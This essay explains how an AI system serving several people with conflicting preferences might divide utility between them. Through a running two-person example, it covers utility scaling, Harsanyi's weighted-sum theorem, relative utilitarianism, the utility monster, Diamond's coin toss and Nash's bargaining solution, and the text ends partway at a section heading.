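# Aligning AI with Several People at Once: Dividing Utility Fairly

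## The problem of serving several people with one objective

Multi-user alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system serve several people whose preferences conflict. Single-user alignment is already hard, because engineers have to find out what one person wants and then build a system that reliably acts on it. With more than one person, someone must also decide how much of what each person wants the system should deliver, and better engineering does not settle that question.

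*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes how helping several people differs from helping one, using a formal model in which a robot has to learn the preferences of the people it helps. With one human, both sides have the same goal, so the human does best by teaching well and the robot by learning well. When several humans want different things, nothing the robot does can match everyone's preferences. Each human also has a motive to exaggerate, since each would rather the robot worked for them than for the group.

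Andrew Critch and David Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), call the two situations single/single and multi/single delegation, counting the humans first and the AI systems second. Their "single human" may be an institution, if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. They doubt that a powerful single-user system would stay single-user for long. Outsiders would want some control over it, and the builders might come into conflict over its use once they saw what it could do, which they may never have discussed while success was uncertain. This is a forecast based on incentives, but milder versions of the situation are already common. An AI agent today usually has a developer, a deploying organisation, an operator and an end user, any of whom may have a claim on what it does. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats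 whose interests come first as partly a normative choice about governance.

Current language models are trained as if they had only one user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, attribute this to two features of training. The data normally put every instruction under the same "user" label, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically trains a model against a single score for everybody, fitted to people's comparisons of its outputs. They gave 26 models requests from several simulated users of different rank. Nearly all the models carried out their instructions less accurately when the requests conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 to 62 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 94.2 to 86.8. But Yang and colleagues supplied the rule for resolving the conflicts themselves (the higher-ranking user wins), so even a perfect score would not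 show that the rule was fair. In their general formula, the AI maximises a weighted sum of the users' utilities, with weights that somebody specifies from outside. The dispute is over where such weights could come from and whether a weighted sum is the right form at all.

### What a utility function records

Suppose, as a running example, that an AI works for two people, Ann and Ben, and can carry out plan X, Y or Z. Ann likes X best, then Z, then Y. Ben likes Y best, then Z, then X.

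These orderings don't show how close Z is to each person's best or worst plan. Ann would rank the plans the same way whether she thought Z was almost as good as X or barely better than Y. We can measure the difference from her choices between gambles. Let her worst plan, Y, have utility 0 and her best plan, X, have utility 1. Suppose she can choose between Z for certain and a gamble that yields X with probability *p* and Y otherwise. She takes the gamble if *p* is close to 1 and Z if *p* is close to 0, and at some value in between she doesn't mind which she gets. If that value is 0.9, Z has utility 0.9 for her. Ben, whose best plan is Y and whose worst is X, finds Z exactly as good as a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of Y and an 80 per cent chance of X, so Z has utility 0.2 for him.

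| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 1 | 0 |
| Plan Y | 0 | 1 |
| Plan Z | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows what Ann and Ben receive if they cannot agree on a plan. Ann would find this outcome exactly as bad as Y, and Ben would find it exactly as bad as X.

The AI may also choose by lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A fair coin toss between X and Z therefore has an expected utility of 0.95 for Ann and 0.1 for Ben. A person's utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the person prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

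Not everyone has a utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a person has one if her preferences meet four conditions. First, she can compare any two gambles. Second, her preferences do not run in a circle. Third, for any outcome she ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good to her. Fourth, mixing the same third possibility into two gambles, with the same probability, does not change which one she prefers. People in laboratory experiments sometimes violate the last condition, so the theory assumes more consistent preferences than most people have. Nearly all the work on dividing an AI's efforts among several people assumes that they meet all four conditions.

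The choice of 0 and 1 as end points was arbitrary. Ann could instead assign 5 to Y and 15 to X. Z would then get 14, because 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 = 14, and her ranking of all gambles would stay the same. The mathematician John Nash stated in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) that if *u* is a utility function for someone, then so is *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*. Rescaling utilities in this way changes the numbers but not the preferences they represent, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature.

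### Why totals and equal shares need a common scale

Rescaling utilities is harmless with one person but causes trouble as soon as there are two, as two familiar ideas of fairness show. Fickinger and colleagues write them as formulas over the utilities *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ of *n* people. The utilitarian criterion picks the option with the largest sum, *u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ. The egalitarian criterion picks the option with the largest minimum, min(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ). For Ann and Ben, this means giving both the same utility, as high as possible.

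In the table, X and Y each have a total utility of 1 and Z has a total of 1.1, so the utilitarian criterion picks Z. The egalitarian criterion picks a lottery with about a 59 per cent chance of Z and a 41 per cent chance of Y, which gives each person an expected utility of about 0.53.

If we now multiply all of Ben's numbers by 10, his preferences stay the same, even between gambles, but both criteria choose differently. The totals become 1 for X, 10 for Y and 2.9 for Z, so the utilitarian criterion picks Y, which gives Ben everything and Ann nothing. The egalitarian criterion picks a lottery with about a 52 per cent chance of X and a 48 per cent chance of Z, which gives both people 0.95 on the new figures. That is nearly everything for Ann, but less than 0.1 on Ben's old scale.

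Adding a constant also changes the outcome, but only under the egalitarian rule. If Ben's original numbers all go up by 0.5, every total rises by 0.5 and Z still wins. The egalitarian lottery shifts to about 88 per cent Z and 12 per cent Y, because Ben now looks better off and the rule compensates Ann.

So "maximise total utility" and "give everyone equal utility" have no definite meaning until somebody fixes the scales. Ann's figures come from her choices between her own prospects, and Ben's from his, but neither of them ever had to choose between a gain for Ann and a gain for Ben. The difference between X and Y could be a spoiled weekend for Ann and a lost home for Ben, and both would still score them 0 and 1.

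Comparisons between people may still be meaningful. Most of us readily judge that one person's broken leg is worse than another's mild headache, and we may well be right. But that judgement draws on something besides the two people's preferences over gambles, such as what we know about pain, and an AI that relied on it would need that further premise too. Setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 would also be such a premise if we used it to compare people. Here it is only a convenient way to write the example down, and it does not imply that Ann's 1 is worth as much as Ben's 1.

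### What efficiency settles

Some choices are better than others however each person's utility is scaled. Suppose Ann and Ben agree to toss a fair coin between X and Y, which gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. Switching to a lottery with a 5/9 chance of Z and a 4/9 chance of Y would give Ann the same 0.5 and Ben about 0.56. Economists call this a Pareto improvement because it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Recognising one only requires comparing each person's own utility before and after the change, and rescaling doesn't affect which of the two is higher.

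The Pareto frontier consists of the outcomes, including lotteries, from which no Pareto improvement is possible. On a graph with Ann's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis, the frontier in the example runs in a straight line from X at (1, 0) to Z at (0.9, 0.2), then in another straight line to Y at (0, 1). Points on the first line are lotteries between X and Z, and points on the second are lotteries between Z and Y. From X to Z, Ann loses 0.1 and Ben gains 0.2. From Z to Y, Ann loses another 0.9 and Ben gains 0.8. Lotteries between X and Y lie inside the frontier, so for each of them the AI could make one person better off without making the other worse off.

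An AI that wastes nothing will choose a point on the frontier, but efficiency alone doesn't determine which one. X, which leaves Ben with nothing, is efficient, and so are Y, which leaves Ann with nothing, and every point between them. Each step along the frontier that helps one person hurts the other.

The disagreement point is the set of utilities that people receive if they reach no agreement, also known as the fallback or BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). A person has no reason to accept a deal that gives her less than this. In the example, the fallback is (0, 0), and every point on the frontier except its two ends gives both people more. Both would prefer any of these deals to no agreement, but they would still disagree about which one to choose. In other cases, a fallback that favours one side can exclude many more deals, which is why people also contest the choice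 of fallback.

An appeal to shared values does not pick out a point on the frontier either. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the overlap between people's preferences shrinks rapidly as their number grows, so that "human values", in the sense of what everybody wants, amount to almost nothing. This goes a little too far. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that people largely agree that a world in which humans could not survive would be bad, and that there may be many other outcomes that nearly everyone ranks below the status quo. Ann and Ben likewise agree that a coin toss between X and Y is better than no agreement. Such consensus can rule out disasters and waste, but it cannot determine where on the frontier the AI should stop, because Ann and Ben disagree about which points on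 it are better.

### What a rule has to fix

A rule that picks a point must either specify three things or work without them: how much each person counts, where the zero of each person's utility lies, and how large its unit is. How much a person counts can be understood as the probability you would assign to being that person if you had to choose for the group before learning which member you were. Equal probabilities seem natural for Ann and Ben, but less so when the group includes people who may never be born.

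Different rules need different items from this list. Maximizing a sum requires knowing how much each person counts and the size of their units, but the zero points don't affect the choice, as when Ben's figures all rose by 0.5. Raising the lowest utility requires the zero points and the units, but not how much each person counts, except to decide who belongs to the group. In a sum, the count and the unit multiply into a single number, the person's weight. A weight of 2 for Ben may express the view that he matters twice as much as Ann, or only that his utilities were written on too small a scale. The AI would behave identically in either case.

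There are four kinds of answer. The first multiplies each person's utility by a weight and has the AI maximise the sum. Its defenders rely on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that an AI that is consistent about gambles and respects Pareto improvements acts as if it were adding weighted utilities. The second, bargaining, treats the division as a deal struck from the disagreement point. The best-known bargaining solution, the Nash solution, maximises the product of everyone's gains over that point, so it needs no common unit of utility. The third is a voting rule, which uses people's rankings or pairwise choices instead of their utilities. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under idealised conditions, the standard way of learning a score from human comparisons already behaves like a voting rule from the eighteenth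 century. The fourth drops the common objective and gives each person a separate share to direct as they like. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a similar version of pluralistic alignment, in which different stakeholders set their own targets and nobody has to combine them.

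## Adding up utilities with weights

The idea that the best decision is the one that produces the most total well-being goes back centuries. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) trace it to Leibniz and Bentham in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. They observe that later utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick argued for the doctrine but assumed without argument that utilities should be added. It was unclear why anyone should add people's utilities rather than multiply them or consider only the worst-off person.

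### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, supplied an argument. Applied to an AI, it has two premises. One is that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, and so does the AI. The other is that the AI respects unanimity: if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the AI, and if someone also strictly prefers it, the AI strictly prefers it too. Neither premise mentions addition. Yet an AI that meets both must rank every gamble *p* by the formula

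*U*(*p*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*p*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*p*) + *c*

Here *u*ᵢ(*p*) is person *i*'s expected utility, the weights *w*ᵢ are all positive, and *c* is a constant that doesn't affect any choice. Karni and Weymark (2024) state the theorem in this form in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. Harsanyi's own unanimity premise was weaker, since it only required indifference whenever everyone was indifferent. That also leads to a weighted sum, but some weights could be negative, in which case the AI would work against those people.

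The graph of Ann's and Ben's utilities, with each lottery as a point, shows why the theorem holds. If two lotteries fall on the same point, Ann and Ben are both indifferent between them, so the AI must be indifferent too. Its ranking therefore depends only on where a lottery lies on the graph.

If the AI ranks two points, P and Q, equally, it is indifferent along the whole straight line between them, because each point on the line is a lottery between P and Q, and its expected utility is an average of two equal numbers. If we mix P and Q each half and half with a third point R, the AI is also indifferent between the two mixtures, and the line joining them is parallel to the line from P to Q. So the AI's indifference lines are straight and parallel. They are also evenly spaced, because a lottery halfway between two lines has the average of their utilities. Only a weighted sum, possibly plus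 a constant, has lines like these. By unanimity, moving right (better for Ann) or up (better for Ben) is an improvement, so both weights are positive and the lines slope downwards. To choose, the AI slides an indifference line outwards and takes the last available point it touches.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof without a graph, and its central step is easy to apply to the example. Suppose a plan V gave both Ann and Ben a utility of 1. A fair coin toss between V and no agreement would then give each of them a 50 per cent chance of 1 and a 50 per cent chance of 0, as would a fair coin toss between X and Y. Both people are indifferent between the two tosses, so the AI must be as well, which means that *U*(V) + *U*(no agreement) = *U*(X) + *U*(Y). If we set *U*(no agreement) to 0, the value of giving both people what they want is the value of giving it to Ann plus the value of giving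 it to Ben.

An egalitarian might object to this step because Ann and Ben do well or badly together in the first gamble, while the second always leaves one of them with nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers accept the unanimity premise for certain outcomes but reject it for gambles. The premise is also much less plausible when people disagree about the probabilities, and then the theorem fails.

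Ann and Ben have a reason to want fixed weights even if they don't care whether their AI is consistent. Suppose the AI can give either 3 units of utility to Ann or 1 to Ben on Monday, and either 1 to Ann or 3 to Ben on Tuesday. Each person adds up their utility over the two days. If the AI tosses a coin each day, each can expect a total of 2. With equal weights, it serves Ann on Monday and Ben on Tuesday, and both get 3. Any fixed ratio of weights between 1/3 and 3 gives the same result. But if the AI strongly favoured Ben on Monday and Ann on Tuesday, each would get only 1. So both people gain from having one set of weights for all decisions, even if they cannot yet agree on which weights to use.

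### The weights are the division

Harsanyi's premises do not determine the weights. If Ann's weight is *w*ₐ and Ben's is *w*ᵦ, the weighted totals in the original example are *w*ₐ for plan X, *w*ᵦ for plan Y and 0.9*w*ₐ + 0.2*w*ᵦ for plan Z. Z beats X when Ann's weight is less than twice Ben's (0.2*w*ᵦ > 0.1*w*ₐ), and it beats Y when Ann's weight is more than 8/9 of Ben's (0.9*w*ₐ > 0.8*w*ᵦ).

| Ann's weight divided by Ben's | Choice | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
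|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.89 | Y | 0 | 1 |
| Between 0.89 and 2 | Z | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Above 2 | X | 1 | 0 |

Choosing the weights therefore amounts to choosing who gets what. The effect of changing them may not match the size of the change. For example, raising the ratio from 0.88 to 0.90 takes Ann from nothing to almost everything she wants, but raising it further to 1.9 has no effect.

A weighted sum also never gives a compromise lottery a higher total than every alternative. The lottery between Z and Y that gives each person about 0.53 has the highest total only when the ratio is exactly 8/9. At that ratio Y, Z and every lottery between them tie, so the AI has no reason to choose that lottery over giving Ben everything.

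The weights are not always unique either. If X and Y were the only plans, Ben's utility would always be 1 minus Ann's. Weights of 2 for Ann and 1 for Ben would then lead to the same choices as weights of 5 and 4, because only the difference between the weights would matter. Karni and Weymark rule out such cases by assuming that, for each person, there are two lotteries that differ in value for that person but not for anyone else. The full example meets this condition. For example, the lottery between Z and Y that improved on a coin toss between X and Y was better for Ben and equally good for Ann.

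Harsanyi's premises also allow the weights to depend on what people want. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give two examples. A planner could give almost no weight to people whose preferences show what the planner considers bad taste, which would be paternalism. Or the planner could give extra weight to people whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's, to protect minorities. Both planners satisfy Harsanyi's premises, so anyone who wants an AI to treat people alike needs another premise.

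### Putting everyone on the same scale

The usual further premise is a normalisation, which fixes the scale of each person's utility function so that the numbers can be added with equal weights. The best-known normalisation sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, and adding up the results is called relative utilitarianism. Ann's and Ben's utilities in the table are already on this scale, so relative utilitarianism picks Z, with a total of 1.1.

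Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, proved that this is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of axioms. They started from the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining individual rankings into a collective one. No rule can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions when there are three or more options. One of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens weakened this condition, mainly so that the strength of people's preferences could count.

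Börgers and Choo reach the same rule from closely related axioms that are easier to explain. They look at the rate at which a planner trades one person's chances against another's. Suppose the planner moves one percentage point of probability from Ben's worst option to his best. How many points could it move from Ann's best option to her worst before the change stopped being worthwhile? Three axioms fix this rate:

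- **Separability.** The rate between Ann and Ben depends only on their own preferences, and not on what anyone else wants. This excludes extra weight for unusual preferences.
- **Invariance.** Some options are redundant, because everyone regards them as equivalent to a lottery over the others. If people change their minds about which lottery a redundant option is equivalent to, the rate stays the same. Together with separability, this makes each person's weight constant and excludes paternalism.
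- **Anonymity.** The rule treats everyone symmetrically, so the rate is one for one.

Dhillon and Mertens use weak monotonicity and continuity axioms where Börgers and Choo use separability. Without continuity, a person's weight could depend on how many others shared her preferences. Börgers and Choo's proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so it doesn't cover Ann and Ben.

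Karni and Weymark's version covers them. They measure how strongly a person prefers one lottery to another by the increase in her chance of getting her best option, instead of her worst, that would matter to her just as much. Under their impartiality axiom, if two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two lotteries and everybody else is indifferent, the planner must be indifferent too. Ann prefers X to Y with strength 1 and Ben prefers Y to X with strength 1, so the AI has to rank X and Y equally, which means that Ann and Ben get equal weights.

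The axiom has force only because Karni and Weymark treat equal changes in probability as equal gains for different people. They acknowledge that this is a normative assumption, which treats people as equally capable of well-being whether or not they are. Economists have continued to look for other ways to derive the same rule, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives it from another set of axioms in Arrow's tradition.

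Another normalisation gives everyone's utilities the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. It divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so the scale depends on the typical spread of a person's utilities and not just on the two extremes. Calculating these averages requires a probability for each option. If X, Y and Z are equally likely, Ann's standard deviation is about 0.45 and Ben's about 0.43. Ann's weight is then about 0.96 times Ben's, and the AI again picks Z. It picks Z whatever probabilities we give the three plans, as long as none is zero.

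### An option that nobody would choose

The standard objection to the 0-to-1 scale is that irrelevant options can change the result. Suppose someone adds a plan W, which has utility 0 for Ann and −1.5 for Ben. Ann finds it as bad as Y, her worst plan, and Ben finds it far worse than any other plan, so no sensible rule would pick it. But Ben's utilities now range from −1.5 to 1, so his weight falls from 1 to 1/2.5, or 0.4, while Ann's stays at 1. The ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's is now 2.5, which is above 2, so the AI switches from Z to X.

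| | Ann | Ben without W | Total without W | Ben with W | Total with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Plan Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plan Z | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.68 | 1.58 |
| Plan W | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Moving from X to Z used to count as a gain of 0.2 for Ben, but now counts as only 0.08, less than the 0.1 that Ann loses. Neither has changed their mind about X, Y or Z. Ben loses everything he had because of an outcome that he would hate and that was never going to happen.

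In reply, Dhillon and Mertens open with a quoted argument that the independence of irrelevant alternatives must fail if comparisons between people have to rest on their preferences. If we know only that Ann prefers X to Z and Ben prefers Z to X, we cannot tell who cares more. To measure how much each of them cares, we need a third option, Y. If Ann would give up Z for a lottery between X and Y only when the chance of Y is at most 10 per cent, then her preference for X over Z is a tenth as strong as her preference for X over Y.

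Börgers and Choo point out that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when everyone has a utility function over lotteries. So any rule that uses only these preferences to rank all the options, respects unanimity and satisfies Arrow's independence condition must be a dictatorship. Relative utilitarianism avoids dictatorship by giving up the independence condition.

But this shows only that some other options must count, not that W must be one of them. A designer could measure everyone's utilities against a list of outcomes fixed in advance, so that adding a plan to the menu would not change anyone's weight. The designer would then have to justify the list. If it contains X and Y but not W, the AI picks Z, and if it also contains W, the AI picks X. An AI can conceive of a great many terrible outcomes, and the choice of which ones to list determines how much each person gets.

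Equal variance reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If X, Y, Z and W are equally likely, Ann's weight is about 1.9 times Ben's, and the AI still narrowly prefers Z. If the AI's list contains two slightly different versions of W, and all five entries are equally likely, the ratio rises to about 2.1 and the AI picks X. The result therefore depends on how many versions of each bad option are on the list. If W has a probability of zero, it has no influence, which seems right for a plan that nobody would choose. But by the same reasoning, X should have a probability of zero if the AI is certain to choose Z, and the probabilities would then depend on the decision they are supposed to help make.

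### Whether one person's gain is comparable with another's

People's preferences do not show how one person's utility compares with another's, so all these normalisations stand in for that comparison. Economists have long doubted that such comparisons are possible. Narens and Skyrms (2017), in *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, quote the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another without anyone being able to find out.

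Harsanyi thought that a rational decision-maker had to compare people's utilities anyway. Someone who bets consistently acts as if she assigned probabilities to events, even where she has little evidence for them. Likewise, he argued, someone who makes consistent and impartial decisions for a group acts as if she compared its members' utilities. The analogy is good, but even an AI that always picks X acts as if it had compared Ann's utility with Ben's. We can work out the AI's weights from its choices, just as we can work out a gambler's probabilities from her bets, but that doesn't show that the weights or the probabilities are right.

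Harsanyi also compared people's utilities directly, by imagining an observer who has an equal chance of taking each person's place, with that person's tastes and other traits. The observer can compare being Ann under plan X with being Ben under plan Y, because both could happen to her. Her preferences over these possibilities put Ann's and Ben's utilities on a single scale, and the equal chances give them equal weights.

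This works if there is only one observer, or if all observers agree. Harsanyi believed they would agree, because people are ultimately alike in what makes them want things. Narens and Skyrms consider that debatable and suggest that people settle on a convention instead. In their example, Adam and Eve both want to respect each other's wishes about who washes the dishes, but disagree about who minds it more. Each has a number for converting Eve's utilities into Adam's. If Adam moves one eighth of the way towards Eve's number after every disagreement, and Eve moves two eighths of the way towards his, the gap shrinks to five eighths of its former size each time. Narens and Skyrms prove that the two numbers converge under any process of this kind in which each disagreement narrows the gap. But the number they converge on depends on where Adam and Eve started and on who gives way faster, so different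 couples with the same preferences could arrive at different conventions.

In larger groups, the conversion rates that pairs agree on can also conflict. Suppose Adam and Eve agree to double Eve's utilities to convert them to Adam's scale, and Adam and a third person, Susanne, agree to double Adam's utilities to convert them to Susanne's scale. Eve's utilities should then be multiplied by four to convert them to Susanne's scale. If Eve and Susanne have separately agreed to multiply by three, the group has no consistent set of weights. The three can fix this if they all talk together. Narens and Skyrms add that agreement becomes harder to reach as the group grows, mainly because its members would need to know everybody's conversion rates.

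If they are right, an AI could not discover the correct weights by studying Ann and Ben more closely. It might help them agree on weights, but there would be no prior fact for the agreement to match. Others think there are such facts, and everyday judgements about pain and hardship give this view some support. On that view, setting the weights is both a factual and a moral question, though people's choices between gambles would still not be enough to answer it.

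Amartya Sen raised a different doubt, about what the numbers in Harsanyi's sum measure. Utilities come from choices between gambles, and they need not be proportional to well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a utility function equal to the square root of well-being, which describes a person who avoids risks to her well-being. Suppose two people have 5 units of well-being each in one outcome, while in another the first has 10 and the second has none. Total well-being is 10 in both, but the utilities add up to about 4.5 in the equal outcome and about 3.2 in the unequal one, so the sum of utilities favours equality. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the way the AI treats inequality between people therefore depends on people's attitudes to risk in their own lives.

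Sen concluded that the theorem does not by itself support utilitarianism, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) try to connect the two with a further assumption. They start with an observer who already ranks outcomes by total utility in the classical sense, and assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. They show that the classical utilities must then also be utilities in the gambling sense. A critic can still reject the assumption about lotteries. This dispute matters a great deal if designers claim that their AI maximises well-being, but little if the AI's job is to satisfy preferences, since the weighted sum does that whatever the numbers measure.

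### The utility monster

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets far more utility from any resource than anyone else does. Someone who maximises total utility would have to give the monster everything. Most people find this absurd and take it as a reason to reject maximising the sum of utilities.

Multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 moves the highest total from Z to Y and turns him into a utility monster. His preferences stay the same, so for an AI that works only from preferences, the monster comes entirely from the choice of scale. The monster is more troubling for someone who thinks that well-being is comparable between people, because a being with vastly greater joys and sorrows might then really exist. Someone who defends maximizing the sum would have to say that this being deserves the share it receives.

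The philosopher Jake Nebel pointed out in an online comment that Harsanyi's premises alone do not imply that utility monsters are possible. That conclusion requires another assumption, such as that utilities have no upper limit. The 0-to-1 scale sets such a limit. A person's utility can differ by at most 1 between any two options, so no one can outweigh two others who both have everything at stake.

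The drawback of this protection is that the normalisation stretches the difference between each person's best and worst options to a full point, even for someone who hardly cares which plan the AI chooses. If Ann could lose a weekend and Ben could lose his home, they count the same. Karni and Weymark cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who held that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction rests on ethical principle, not scientific proof. Equal treatment may be a good principle for an AI that cannot verify anyone's feelings, but plan W shows that the 0-to-1 scale can also make someone count for less because he has more to fear, which is hard to defend as equal treatment.

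### Diamond's coin toss

Suppose that Z is unavailable and that Ann and Ben have equal weights. X and Y each have a total of 1, and so does a fair coin toss between them. The AI is therefore indifferent between tossing a coin and choosing X, which Ann wants. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better, because it gives Ben a fair chance and X gives him none. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces a line of criticism to Diamond's comment. Sen developed this criticism, and Harsanyi answered it in 1975.

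Changing the weights doesn't help, because the toss always scores the average of X and Y, which can't be higher than both. An AI that strictly preferred the toss to both plans would not be maximising expected utility. It would violate the condition that mixing the same third possibility into two gambles leaves their ranking unchanged. Diamond accepted this. He thought the condition was reasonable for a person's own choices, but not for choices on behalf of a group.

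Harsanyi replied that decisions for a group should meet the same standards of rationality as private ones. He doubted that the toss had any value of its own. He added that if equal chances did matter, people could be thought of as having already had them in the lottery that determined who was born into which life. That probably wouldn't satisfy Ben, but the appeal to rationality is stronger. If an AI prefers tossing a coin to choosing X, and the coin comes up for X, the AI again faces a choice between X for certain and a fair toss. By its own ranking, it should toss again. To stop, it has to take into account that Ben has already had his chance.

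The philosopher John Broome replied that if it is unfair to deny Ben a chance, the unfairness is something bad that happens to Ben, and it belongs in the description of the outcome. "X after a fair toss" and "X without one" are then different outcomes. Suppose Ben's utility is 0 if X follows a fair toss and −0.1 if it doesn't, and that Ann likewise loses 0.1 if Y is chosen without a toss. The expected utilities still add up to 1 with the toss, but to only 0.9 if the AI chooses X or Y without one. The AI will now toss the coin and keep to the result, maximising the sum of expected utilities at both steps.

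Broome's reply saves the theorem, but if we may redescribe outcomes whenever a choice looks inconsistent, the premises rule out hardly any pattern of choices. Redescribing outcomes also conflicts with an assumption in Harsanyi's proof. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that Harsanyi assumed, though he did not say so at first, that one person's outcomes can be freely combined with another's. They consider this acceptable, since ethics can deal with cases that are merely logically possible. But even in theory, nobody can receive "X after a fair toss" when there has been no toss. Other proofs do without the assumption, though the weights may then no longer be unique.

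An AI's designers can use Broome's approach by counting the denial of a chance as a loss to the person denied it. Someone must then choose the size of that loss as well as the weights. Designers who want the AI to favour an even split from the start may prefer a rule such as Nash's, which can select a compromise lottery directly and needs no common scale.

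## Bargaining solutions

Maximizing a weighted sum of utilities can leave one person with no gain. If Ann's weight is less than 8/9 of Ben's, the AI carries out plan Y, and Ann does no better than she would with no agreement. She then has no reason to accept the AI, but Ben may need her to, for instance because she pays half the cost. The case for treating the AI's objective as a bargain starts from this need for consent. An AI with this objective looks for a deal that both people prefer to no agreement, and divides the gains from cooperating between them.

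*The Bargaining Problem* works out how much two people should each expect to gain from a deal if they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. An AI that knew Ann's and Ben's utility functions could make the same calculation, so they wouldn't have to haggle over the deal themselves. However, people may have reasons to misreport their utility functions.

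### Nash's product rule

Nash began with four conditions that a solution should meet. It should be efficient, so that no other available outcome is better for both people. If swapping Ann's and Ben's utilities leaves the set of available outcomes unchanged, both should get the same utility, which for Nash expressed their equal bargaining skill. Rescaling either person's utility function should not change which outcome is chosen. And if some outcomes are removed but the solution is still available, it should remain the solution.

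The last condition, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the controversial one. It differs from Arrow's condition of the same name, which concerns changes in people's preferences rather than in their options. Nash defended it by imagining two people who agree on which deal would be fair if they could choose from a long list. They should then be willing to promise not to pursue some of the other options, which shortens the list but leaves the fair deal the same.

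Only one rule meets all four conditions. It picks the outcome with the largest product of gains,

(*u*ₐ − *d*ₐ) × (*u*ᵦ − *d*ᵦ)

where *d*ₐ and *d*ᵦ are Ann's and Ben's utilities at the disagreement point. Both are 0 in the example, so the AI maximises Ann's utility times Ben's. X and Y have a product of 0, and Z has a product of 0.18. In a lottery that yields Z with probability *q* and Y otherwise, Ann expects 0.9*q* and Ben expects 1 − 0.8*q*. The product of these is largest when *q* is 0.625. So the AI gives Z a 62.5 per cent chance and Y a 37.5 per cent chance. Ann gets 0.5625, Ben gets 0.5, and the product is about 0.281.

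Multiplying the gains amounts to comparing them in percentage terms. In one of Nash's own examples, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Under one trade, Bill gains 14 units of utility and Jack gains 4. If Bill also hands over a ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, their gains become 12 and 5. The total falls from 18 to 17, but Bill's gain shrinks by only a seventh while Jack's grows by a quarter. The product therefore rises from 56 to 60, so Nash's solution includes the ball.

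This is also why the units don't matter under Nash's rule, and why nobody can become a utility monster by having larger numbers. If we multiply all of Ann's numbers by 10, the product for every outcome becomes ten times as large, so the same lottery still comes first. Maximizing the sum instead would switch the choice from Z to X, because the totals would be 10 for X, 9.2 for Z and 1 for Y.

The example illustrates Nash's proof. We first rescale each person's utility so that both get exactly 1 at the point with the largest product. This multiplies Ann's numbers by 16/9 and Ben's by 2, which puts X at about (1.78, 0), Z at (1.6, 0.4) and Y at (0, 2). No available point now has a total above 2, because otherwise the AI could move slightly towards it from (1, 1) and raise the product above its maximum of 1. So all the outcomes that leave nobody below the fallback lie in the triangle with corners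 (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle is symmetric between Ann and Ben, so if every point in it were available, symmetry and efficiency would require (1, 1). Removing the points that are not available leaves (1, 1) in the set, so by the independence condition it is still the solution.

The same argument shows that, with two people, Nash's rule always gives each at least half of the most they could have gained without pushing the other below the fallback. On this scale, each person gains 1 and could have gained at most 2. With *n* people, each gets at least 1/*n* of the most they could have gained. In the example, Ben gets exactly half, compared with only a fifth under plan Z.

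People need not count equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply Nash's rule to one person who is unsure which of several moral theories is right, and raise each theory's gain to a power that reflects the person's confidence in it. We can do the same for people. If Ann counts twice as much as Ben, the AI squares her gain before multiplying it by his, and maximises the product. The chance of Z then rises to 5/6, which gives Ann 0.75 and Ben about 0.33.

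### An equal fraction for everyone

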